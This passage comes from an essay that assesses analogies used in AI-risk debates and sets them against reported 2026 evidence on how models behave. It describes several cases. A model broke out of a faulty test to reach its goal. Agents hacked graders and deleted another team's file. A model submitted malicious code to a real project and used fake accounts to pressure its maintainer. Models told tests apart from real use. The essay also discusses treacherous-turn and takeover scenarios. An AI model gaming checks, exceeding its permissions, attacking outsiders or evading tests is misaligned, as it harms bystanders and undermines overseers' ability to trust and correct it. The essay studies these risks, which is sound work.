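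Christiano's argument also depends on how much an AI would want for itself. Yudkowsky expects it to want everything, because companies train AI to solve hard problems and therefore to be persistent. His example is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. The program failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found a way into the system running the test, started a new copy of the program and made it print the text. This is good evidence of persistence at a set task, but it doesn't show that the model wanted anything once the task was over.

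### Ants in charge of humans

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer turns the comparison round. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, supposes that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and asks what instructions the ants should have given. He wants to know whether people could usefully direct a superintelligence even if it were willing to obey. His humans describe the results in seven short memoirs:

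| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Help with tasks the ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | A disease destroys colonies and the humans have no idea what to do |
| Seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They breed anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| Study the world in their spare time, but help only as before | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing new about it |
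| Give information but never act | They can tell the ants where food is but can't explain disease |
| Act on their own theories, but only in ways the ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal drug |
| Anything that leaves the anthills unchanged | They colonise the galaxy to protect the ants, who never leave the Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood everything | A council argues about whether ants would like to travel near the speed of light |

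The memoirs correspond to real proposals for AI, such as building a system that only answers questions. Conitzer argues that every instruction simple enough for ants either prevents most of the help humans could give or leaves humans to decide what is good for ants. Only the anteater farms leave the ants clearly worse off than if they had no human servants, so most of his examples concern lost benefits. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive might be satisfied with several of those outcomes.

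Conitzer admits that the ant comparison is "very much broken" in some ways, since ants could never have aligned humans with their interests and both species evolved. He argues that this doesn't matter because he is asking only what success would look like. A more serious difference is that people can learn. Humans went from blaming bad air for infections to making antibiotics within about a century, while ants will never understand what an infection is. Conitzer considers whether people, with enough time and help, could understand anything important that a superintelligence knows. He finds this more plausible than the idea that AI will hardly surpass us, but sees no grounds for confidence in it. He notes that physicists still lack an intuitive understanding of quantum mechanics after a hundred years.

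Conitzer suspects that many researchers who work on aligning superintelligence have a more modest AI in mind, one that is faster than people or better at engineering but not beyond human understanding. He thinks their work is still valuable, because such an AI could also be very dangerous. For an AI as far above us as we are above ants, he believes people would first have to answer some of the hardest questions in philosophy, including whether there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them and act on them without our guidance. He warns that we might not like the result, since the right thing to do could be to let humanity die out and fill the universe with lizards.

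## What changes when the weaker side builds the stronger one

People build AI, whereas ants had no influence over how humans turned out and the Aztecs didn't train the Spaniards. Conitzer therefore had to imagine ants that had somehow made humans serve them. People choose the writing AI learns from, reward some of its behaviour and discourage the rest, test it before release, and decide what it can connect to. Many critics think this influence defeats the comparisons to ants and aliens.

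The fact that humans build AI may be a critical difference, in Bartha's terms, at least for the indifference claim. Nobody selected humans for being considerate to ants, so unsurprisingly most of us aren't. AI companies do select models for consideration towards people, if only because a model that insults or misleads its users loses customers. The difference doesn't affect whether far more capable minds are possible. It affects who would win a conflict only if the builders keep some control over the AI.

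### Belrose and Pope's case for optimism

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the best-known case for optimism in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, which they call "a tail risk worth considering". Steven Byrnes, who quotes the estimate in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, is much more pessimistic.

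Their main argument is that developers have far more control over an AI than anyone has over a person. A neural network's behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, its *parameters*. During training, a program measures how far the network's output is from what the developers asked for. This error is the *loss*, *L*. The program then works out how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, and changes them all at once:

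new *θ* = *θ* − *η* × ∇*L*(*θ*)

Here *θ* is the list of parameters, ∇*L*(*θ*) is how steeply the loss rises with each of them, and *η* is a small number that keeps the steps short. Parents can respond only to what a child says and does, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. Belrose and Pope expect gradient descent, which adjusts every parameter, to work at least as well. They think it would also tend to remove a secret plan to betray the developers, because the parts of the network that held the plan could be used to reduce the loss instead.

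Byrnes objected that a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain won't necessarily overwrite it. He also doubted that the argument would apply if future AI learned very differently from today's language models. Belrose later defended the argument, saying it requires only a training method that changes the AI's internals directly.

Belrose and Pope also think values are among the easier things for an AI to learn. Nearly everyone in a society understands its basic moral rules, so the rules can't be very complicated, and human writing is full of them. A language model should therefore learn them long before it is capable enough to be dangerous. An alien invader would not have learned from human writing, so even the slight concern for people that Christiano thinks might save us is easier to imagine in an AI that did.

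Developers can also run experiments on an AI that nobody can run on a person. They can put the same model through the same situation thousands of times, change one detail and erase its memory after each run. Pope expects methods of controlling AI to improve quickly for this reason. An AI also starts out inside companies that can restrict what it can access, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, whereas Moctezuma had no say in what Cortés brought ashore.

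### Good scores and good motives

Soares replies to Belrose and Pope in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*. He agrees that an AI will be able to work out what people want, but doubts that it will care. He thinks their argument about values confuses knowing what people want with caring about it.

Training selects for behaviour that scores well, and different motives can produce the same score. Suppose a company trains a model on 100 programming tasks, each with an automatic test. Two of the tests are faulty, and only a trick will pass them. A model that tries to do what the programmer meant scores 98, while one that tries to pass by any means scores 100, so training favours the second. If the company repairs the faulty tests, both models score 100. Perfect grading would therefore stop training from favouring the wrong motive, but it wouldn't make training favour the right one.

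Optimists can answer that training may find the honest motive first, because that motive may be simpler or closer to what the model has already learned from human writing. Nobody knows how often this happens, and much of the disagreement depends on it.

Soares also thinks having an AI's parameters is very different from understanding them. Researchers are slowly learning to read networks, but he expects the same knowledge to help companies build more capable AI before it helps them make AI safe. His other objection is that with a powerful enough AI "you die if you get it wrong", so nobody can retrain it and try again. Belrose and Pope expect mistakes to show up first in weaker systems, where developers can correct them. That would not be enough if some failures appeared only once an AI was strong enough to win. Even if a safe method existed, Byrnes would still worry that somebody might not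 use it.

### What evolution selected for

Pessimists support this reply by pointing to natural selection, the one process known to have produced human-level intelligence. It favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but it produced people who enjoy sugar and sex and who now use artificial sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that AI companies will likewise not get what they train for.

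Human evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that pursues another. It doesn't show how often this happens, and critics think AI training is too different from evolution for the comparison to make the same result likely. Another objection is that evolution has no purpose, so nothing went wrong when people invented contraception. That is true, but AI companies do have purposes, so the same kind of mismatch would matter to them.

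A better objection is that evolution and AI training adjust different things. Evolution could change only genes, and the human genome holds about six billion bits, far too few to set trillions of brain connections one by one. Genes build a brain that learns most of what it values during life. AI training changes a network's connections directly, and it gives far more feedback than a creature's survival or death does. Pope has also argued that someone who grows up eating ice cream and likes it has learned from rewards in the ordinary way. Our ancestors never had ice cream, but no brain trained in their world was moved into ours and began to behave differently.

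*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) attacks a more specific use of the comparison. The *sharp left turn* is Soares's term for the point when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour doesn't. Human abilities seem to have leapt ahead in this way. Like Chapman, Pope attributes the leap to culture, which let people pass on what they learned. For most of evolution, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. AI already learns from human culture, so the same gain isn't available to it. Pope argues that to repeat the human leap by the same mechanism, developers would have to build a second learning process inside the first, give it billions of times more power and no goal that refers to human values, and let it run unsupervised.

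Some critics answered that many animals pass on what they learn, for example by teaching their young, so Pope's account of history is speculative. Others thought that models which reason at length before answering had made AI somewhat more like his second learning process. One argued that if we ignored every historical case whose mechanism differs from AI's, we would have almost none left. But Bartha's tests also require a mechanism, as Pope does. Evolution gives a reason to check whether trained models have the motives their developers intended, and by late 2026 researchers could check this directly, at least in part.

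### How the models of 2026 behave

Models often cheat on the tasks people give them. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that hack the automatic tests of their work and reason explicitly about fooling the grader, sometimes despite instructions not to. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. We would expect this if training rewards good scores rather than good work.

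Cheating rates differ enormously between models, however. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat in 25 ordinary work scenarios. In one run, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Training therefore doesn't inevitably produce frequent cheating, which supports the optimists.

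Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the claim that such cheating is a warning about more important work. That is plausible, but a low rate of cheating in one setting may not carry over to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated. Companies increasingly run agents in large teams, so tests of single agents may overstate their honesty.

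#### An attack on real people

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

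In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the attack in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run. When they also told it not to attack, it did so in three of 25 runs.

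This is closer to Soares's distinction between knowing and caring than to anything in the ant comparison. Anthropic investigated similar incidents and found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence, so Mythos 5 doesn't support the idea that today's models secretly want power. But the indifference claim doesn't require a desire for power, and Mythos 5 did give too little weight to the people in its way.

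Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios:

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or not allowed |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or not allowed |
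| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or not allowed |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or not allowed |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or not allowed |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less, while OpenAI's became worse with each release in the table. The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the one for Opus 5.5, because a more capable model might overcome the practical obstacles. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because its output described the results as fabricated in 89% of runs, and it might act differently if it treated them as real.

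The improvement at Anthropic looks like the process Belrose and Pope described, in which developers find a fault in one model and correct it in the next. Anthropic also found that more training on good conduct reduced the biased reasoning behind the attacks. But the newer models were much more likely to suspect they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better motives and how much from being better at recognising a test.

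Testing before release has a mixed record too. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 better behaved than other developers' models, and later admitted that its tests had given no warning of conduct this serious. But UK AISI found GPT-6 Astra's attacks before the model's public release, as it reports in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

### Christiano's warning

Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, as Field reports. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In a takeover, he said, AI systems would "call the shots", and an ordinary person or a president who wanted to stop them would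 be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

The figure is one expert's judgement, and nobody can derive it from cheating rates. It isn't directly comparable with Belrose and Pope's 1%, since people could survive a takeover. But it shows that someone who helped develop today's training methods can still distrust them.

Christiano also said that an AI could recruit human allies and "play off humans with conflicting goals", according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). Cortés did this in Mexico after arriving as a stranger, but an AI that people built would already be working for companies and governments that compete with each other. Starting inside human institutions makes an AI easier to restrict at first, but also gives it more people to recruit if the restrictions fail.

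All the evidence from 2026 comes from models whose work people can still check. Gray Swan can count cheating because its researchers know what honest work on those tasks looks like. If a far more capable AI produced designs that nobody could evaluate, developers could not count how often it cheated or train it not to. Such an AI would probably also be better at recognising tests. In other experiments, UK AISI found that two Claude models did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked.

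## How much weight these comparisons deserve

Cheating rates and simulated attacks are evidence about AI itself. Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, argues that people should largely replace comparisons with evidence and detailed arguments. He lists ten comparisons from writers and researchers, including alien slaves, an engineered virus, nuclear weapons and a spell that summons something unknown. Barnett accepts using them to explain an idea, but argues that they establish almost nothing about how real AI systems will behave. He also objects that they leave listeners thinking the speaker has a specific and credible model of AI.

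### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Barnett thinks people often choose comparisons to fit a conclusion they already hold. His main example is a podcast in which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. However well you raise it, she said, "it could just tear off your face when it's an adult". Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows how a carefully raised creature could turn on its owner, but sees no reason to think AI is more like a chimpanzee than a dog.

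People have bred dogs for thousands of years to get on with humans, and have never done this with chimpanzees. A good question to ask about AI is therefore whether training changes its motives as deeply as breeding changed those of dogs. The question is easy to miss if you hear only one of the two comparisons. Chris Leong, who commented on Barnett's essay, recommends always pairing an analogy with a plausible rival and explaining which is better. Other comparisons can be paired in the same way:

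| Worrying comparison | Reassuring rival | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A chimpanzee raised by people | A golden retriever | Whether training shapes an AI's motives or only its behaviour |
| Human evolution | What one person learns in a lifetime | Which of the two AI training resembles |
| Aliens | Human children | Whether an AI that learns from human writing comes to care about people |
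| Gorillas, whose fate depends on humans | Google Maps | Whether the AI pursues goals of its own |

Barnett also expects a future in which AIs are "born directly into our society" and do jobs that people do now. A critic replied that this makes readers think of children, most of whom grow up harmless. Barnett answered that the wording was deliberately evocative and wasn't meant as an argument, and he added a note to the essay to clarify this. The exchange shows how hard it is to describe a future AI without comparing it to something.

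David Manheim, another commenter, made a more serious objection. He argued that Barnett calls his expectations a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends" but offers no detailed model or concrete predictions, whereas someone who argues from an analogy at least makes clear where their conclusion comes from. This objection is now weaker for existing models, because researchers can count how often they cheat, but it still applies to superintelligence, which nobody can test.

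Other readers said Barnett was criticising the wrong thing, because whether a comparison is good depends on the point someone uses it to make. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and people accept the comparison even though fields aren't made of string. Bartha's tests also imply that a difference between two things defeats an analogy only if the argument depends on their being alike in that respect.

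### Analogies and reference classes

Barnett accepts comparisons as evidence only when someone looks for every relevant case, including those that don't fit their view, and counts how often each outcome occurred. Such a set of cases is called a *reference class*. An insurer uses one to estimate the chance that a house will burn down, and few people would dispute which houses belong in it.

People disagree about which reference class superintelligence belongs to. Some put it with new technologies, which have never wiped out humanity, and others with the arrival of more intelligent species, which has often gone badly for other species. Yudkowsky calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis". One commenter suggested that analogies and reference classes differ only in degree, and that the best classes are those that hardly anyone disputes.

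Combining the classes doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the technology class suggests a 1% chance of catastrophe and the species class suggests 50%. If *w* is the weight given to the species class, the combined estimate is

*w* × 0.50 + (1 − *w*) × 0.01

This is about 6% if *w* is 0.1, 26% if it is 0.5 and 45% if it is 0.9. The answer depends mostly on the weight, and we can't determine the weight from either class. Trying several weights at least shows how much of a disagreement comes from the choice of weight.

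A single case can still refute the claim that something never happens. Kokotajlo's example of the conquistadors refutes the claim that small forces never take over. But it is easy to claim too much for such cases. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within about a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Stuart Russell tells this story to people who are sure that superintelligence is impossible. It shows that a great expert can wrongly rule something out. It doesn't show that superintelligence is possible, because experts have also been right to rule things out, such as perpetual motion machines.

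Optimists make a similar mistake when they point out that people once worried about coffee. Some fears turn out to be baseless, but people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. To learn anything about AI from such examples, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, or that AI resembles one group more than the other.

### "AI is different"

The 2026 essay *But AI is Different* complains that people who worry about AI dismiss every reassuring comparison. It gives three examples:

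- People have controlled slaves and other coerced populations for thousands of years, so they can control AI. The worried reply is that slaves had human goals and limited power.
- Humans and chimpanzees don't relentlessly maximise anything, so there is no reason to expect AI to. The reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find something to maximise, and ways to do it that we can't foresee.
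- AI shows no sign of runaway self-improvement, because progress depends on building more computers. The reply is that a more capable system would get round this limit.

According to the essay, no observation can count against these replies. Superintelligence is supposed to be unlike anything seen before and able to overcome any obstacle, and nobody has described it precisely enough to rule out any difference from past cases that the argument needs. In the essay's view, this is why people who know the same facts can put the risk at 0.01 or at 0.5.

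The criticism is fair when applied to the reply that enough intelligence will always find a way. No amount of intelligence would let anyone predict a thirteenth bounce in Heninger's pinball game. The criticism is less fair when applied to the reply about slaves, which names specific differences that affect whether control would work. The precedent isn't very reassuring anyway, since enslaved people in Haiti defeated their masters and founded a state. AI companies already rely heavily on AI to develop new models, so observations can inform the dispute over self-improvement.

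Optimists also say that AI is different. Pope rejects the comparison with evolution because AI training works differently, and many critics reject the ant comparison because people build AI. Pointing out a difference weakens a comparison only if the critic can explain why it affects the conclusion. Cotra did this when she rejected the comparison with Google Maps, whose code engineers write by hand, unlike the behaviour of a neural network.

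The essay also argues that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so predictions about an unprecedented technology should be even less reliable. A commenter called Luci, which describes itself as an autonomous AI agent, replied that this counts equally against the sceptics, because anyone who confidently groups AI with past technologies is also predicting how something unprecedented will turn out. Luci concluded that people should be very uncertain and therefore cautious. The uncertainty follows from the argument, but whether people should be cautious also depends on the downsides of caution.

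Another commenter noted that although electricity and television didn't automate all mental work, there was never a clear way for them to, as there is for AI. *AI is not normal technology* makes a related point in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI may still be a different kind of thing from earlier technologies even if it changes the world gradually.

### Danaher and the unknowable mind

Some warnings about AI assume that we can't understand a superior mind at all. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the philosopher John Danaher compares one such warning to a defence of belief in God. Atheists argue that a good and all-powerful God would not permit pointless suffering, and that some suffering seems pointless. *Sceptical theists* answer that we know too little to call it pointless, because God may have reasons we can't understand.

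Danaher finds the same argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Critics had suggested testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaved well. Bostrom replied that a hostile AI might behave well until it was too strong to stop, which he called the *treacherous turn*. In both debates, one side cites how things seem, and the other replies that a far superior mind may have hidden reasons for making them seem that way.

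According to sceptical theism, any suffering might serve some greater good, so a believer who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree can't be sure that helping is right. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn creates a similar problem, though only for beliefs about AI. If an AI can hide its intelligence, a dangerous one might already exist. He suggests that IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might be waiting for its chance.

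Danaher draws two opposite conclusions and doesn't choose between them. One is that an idea with such absurd consequences must be wrong, and that we should trust careful testing as we trust the sun to rise. The other is that Bostrom is right but not worried enough, so people should stop all AI research at once. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who shares many of Bostrom's concerns, at first thought it unfair to compare Bostrom to sceptical theists, because they doubt their own judgement now, while Bostrom was describing a future AI. He changed his mind because of the suggestion that such an AI might already exist, and called the parallel "highly worrying".

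There is a position between Danaher's two conclusions, because how much a test tells us depends on how often a hostile AI would pass it. Suppose you think an AI is equally likely to be safe or hostile, and a safe one always passes. If a hostile one passes 20% of the time, then after a pass the probability that the AI is safe is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83

If a hostile AI always passes, the probability that the AI being tested is hostile stays at 0.5 after a pass. The treacherous turn can therefore make a good test result worthless, but it can't show that an AI is hostile, which takes other evidence. Researchers have also begun to measure how well models recognise tests, which was not possible with Watson. UK AISI found that models could tell its tests from real use when asked, which is a good reason to trust passes less, but not to ignore them.

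Saying that a superintelligence would be unknowable can also undermine the warnings this claim is meant to support. One critic of sceptical theism argues that it weakens every argument for God's existence, because they all depend on claims about what God would do. Likewise, someone who says that a superintelligence will think "in dimensions you can't conceive of", as the engineer Kevin Warwick put it, can't also be confident that it will want our atoms. Yudkowsky's chess comparison avoids this problem, because only the engine's moves are unknown.

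### What persuades people

A comparison can be persuasive without being good evidence, and vice versa. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the closest thing to a test of the animal comparisons, a survey in which about 570 Americans read arguments that AI might destroy humanity and said how likely they thought this was. One of the arguments, the "second species" argument, is close to Russell's gorilla problem. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* presents it with a picture of an orangutan and the question of whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans.

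The second-species argument was only moderately persuasive. Arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools or events moving too fast, raised the estimates more. An appeal to expert opinion was the least persuasive, although the views of people who study AI are surely better evidence than a comparison with orangutans.

All the effects were small. When people read the arguments without counterarguments, their estimates rose by an average of 1.3%. When they also read counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, to find out whether the presence of any objection had caused the drop. The answers also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, which has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

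Other studies have tested themes and stories, with similar results. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that the claim that AI is "dehumanizing" did much better than the argument it replaced. Respondents also disbelieved many of the miraculous health benefits in a script defending AI.

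Stories about individuals work well too. For *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and colleagues wrote short stories about dangers such as deepfakes and chemical weapons. They recommend vivid stories, ideally about an identifiable victim, to anyone who wants to increase concern, though naming a victim doesn't make a danger more likely.

Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The University of Zurich reports that people stayed concerned about present harms even after reading apocalyptic warnings. This answers one objection to dramatic comparisons, but it doesn't show whether the comparisons are sound.

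AI researchers and the public seem to want different things. In a 2022 pilot study, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 researchers who had written machine-learning papers to rate introductory readings on AI safety. The researchers preferred technical pieces, mostly by others in their field. According to *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, they often complained about philosophical approaches and speculation, and asked for empirical evidence. The sample was tiny, but the result suggests that an analogy to ants would be a poor way to persuade AI researchers.

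### Comparisons in policy

None of these studies tested officials, who also rely on comparisons. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has catalogued 55 ways of describing AI, including as a brain, a tool and a weapon, and what each might imply for policy. He warns that once lawmakers are used to a bad analogy, it can lead to ineffective or even dangerous laws.

The comparison people choose can determine which institutions they propose. Those who compare AI to nuclear technology often want an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Those who compare it to climate change suggest a scientific panel like the IPCC, which takes years to prepare each major assessment. That pace suits the climate better than AI, whose abilities can change a lot in months. Climate scientists also agree about the basic danger far more than AI researchers do.

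The journalist Derek Thompson argues that the most urgent disputes about AI policy are really about whether AI is a normal technology. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". Someone who compares AI to cars will probably look for the equivalent of seat belts and driving tests, which would do little against something that could turn into a weapon.

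Ordinary people's attitudes toward AI also vary with the metaphors they use for it. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from the American public and measured how human, warm and competent the metaphors made AI seem. The metaphors and these impressions together accounted for about 21% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18% of the variation in their willingness to use it. The figures don't show that metaphors change attitudes, because someone who already distrusts AI may be more likely to call it a thief.
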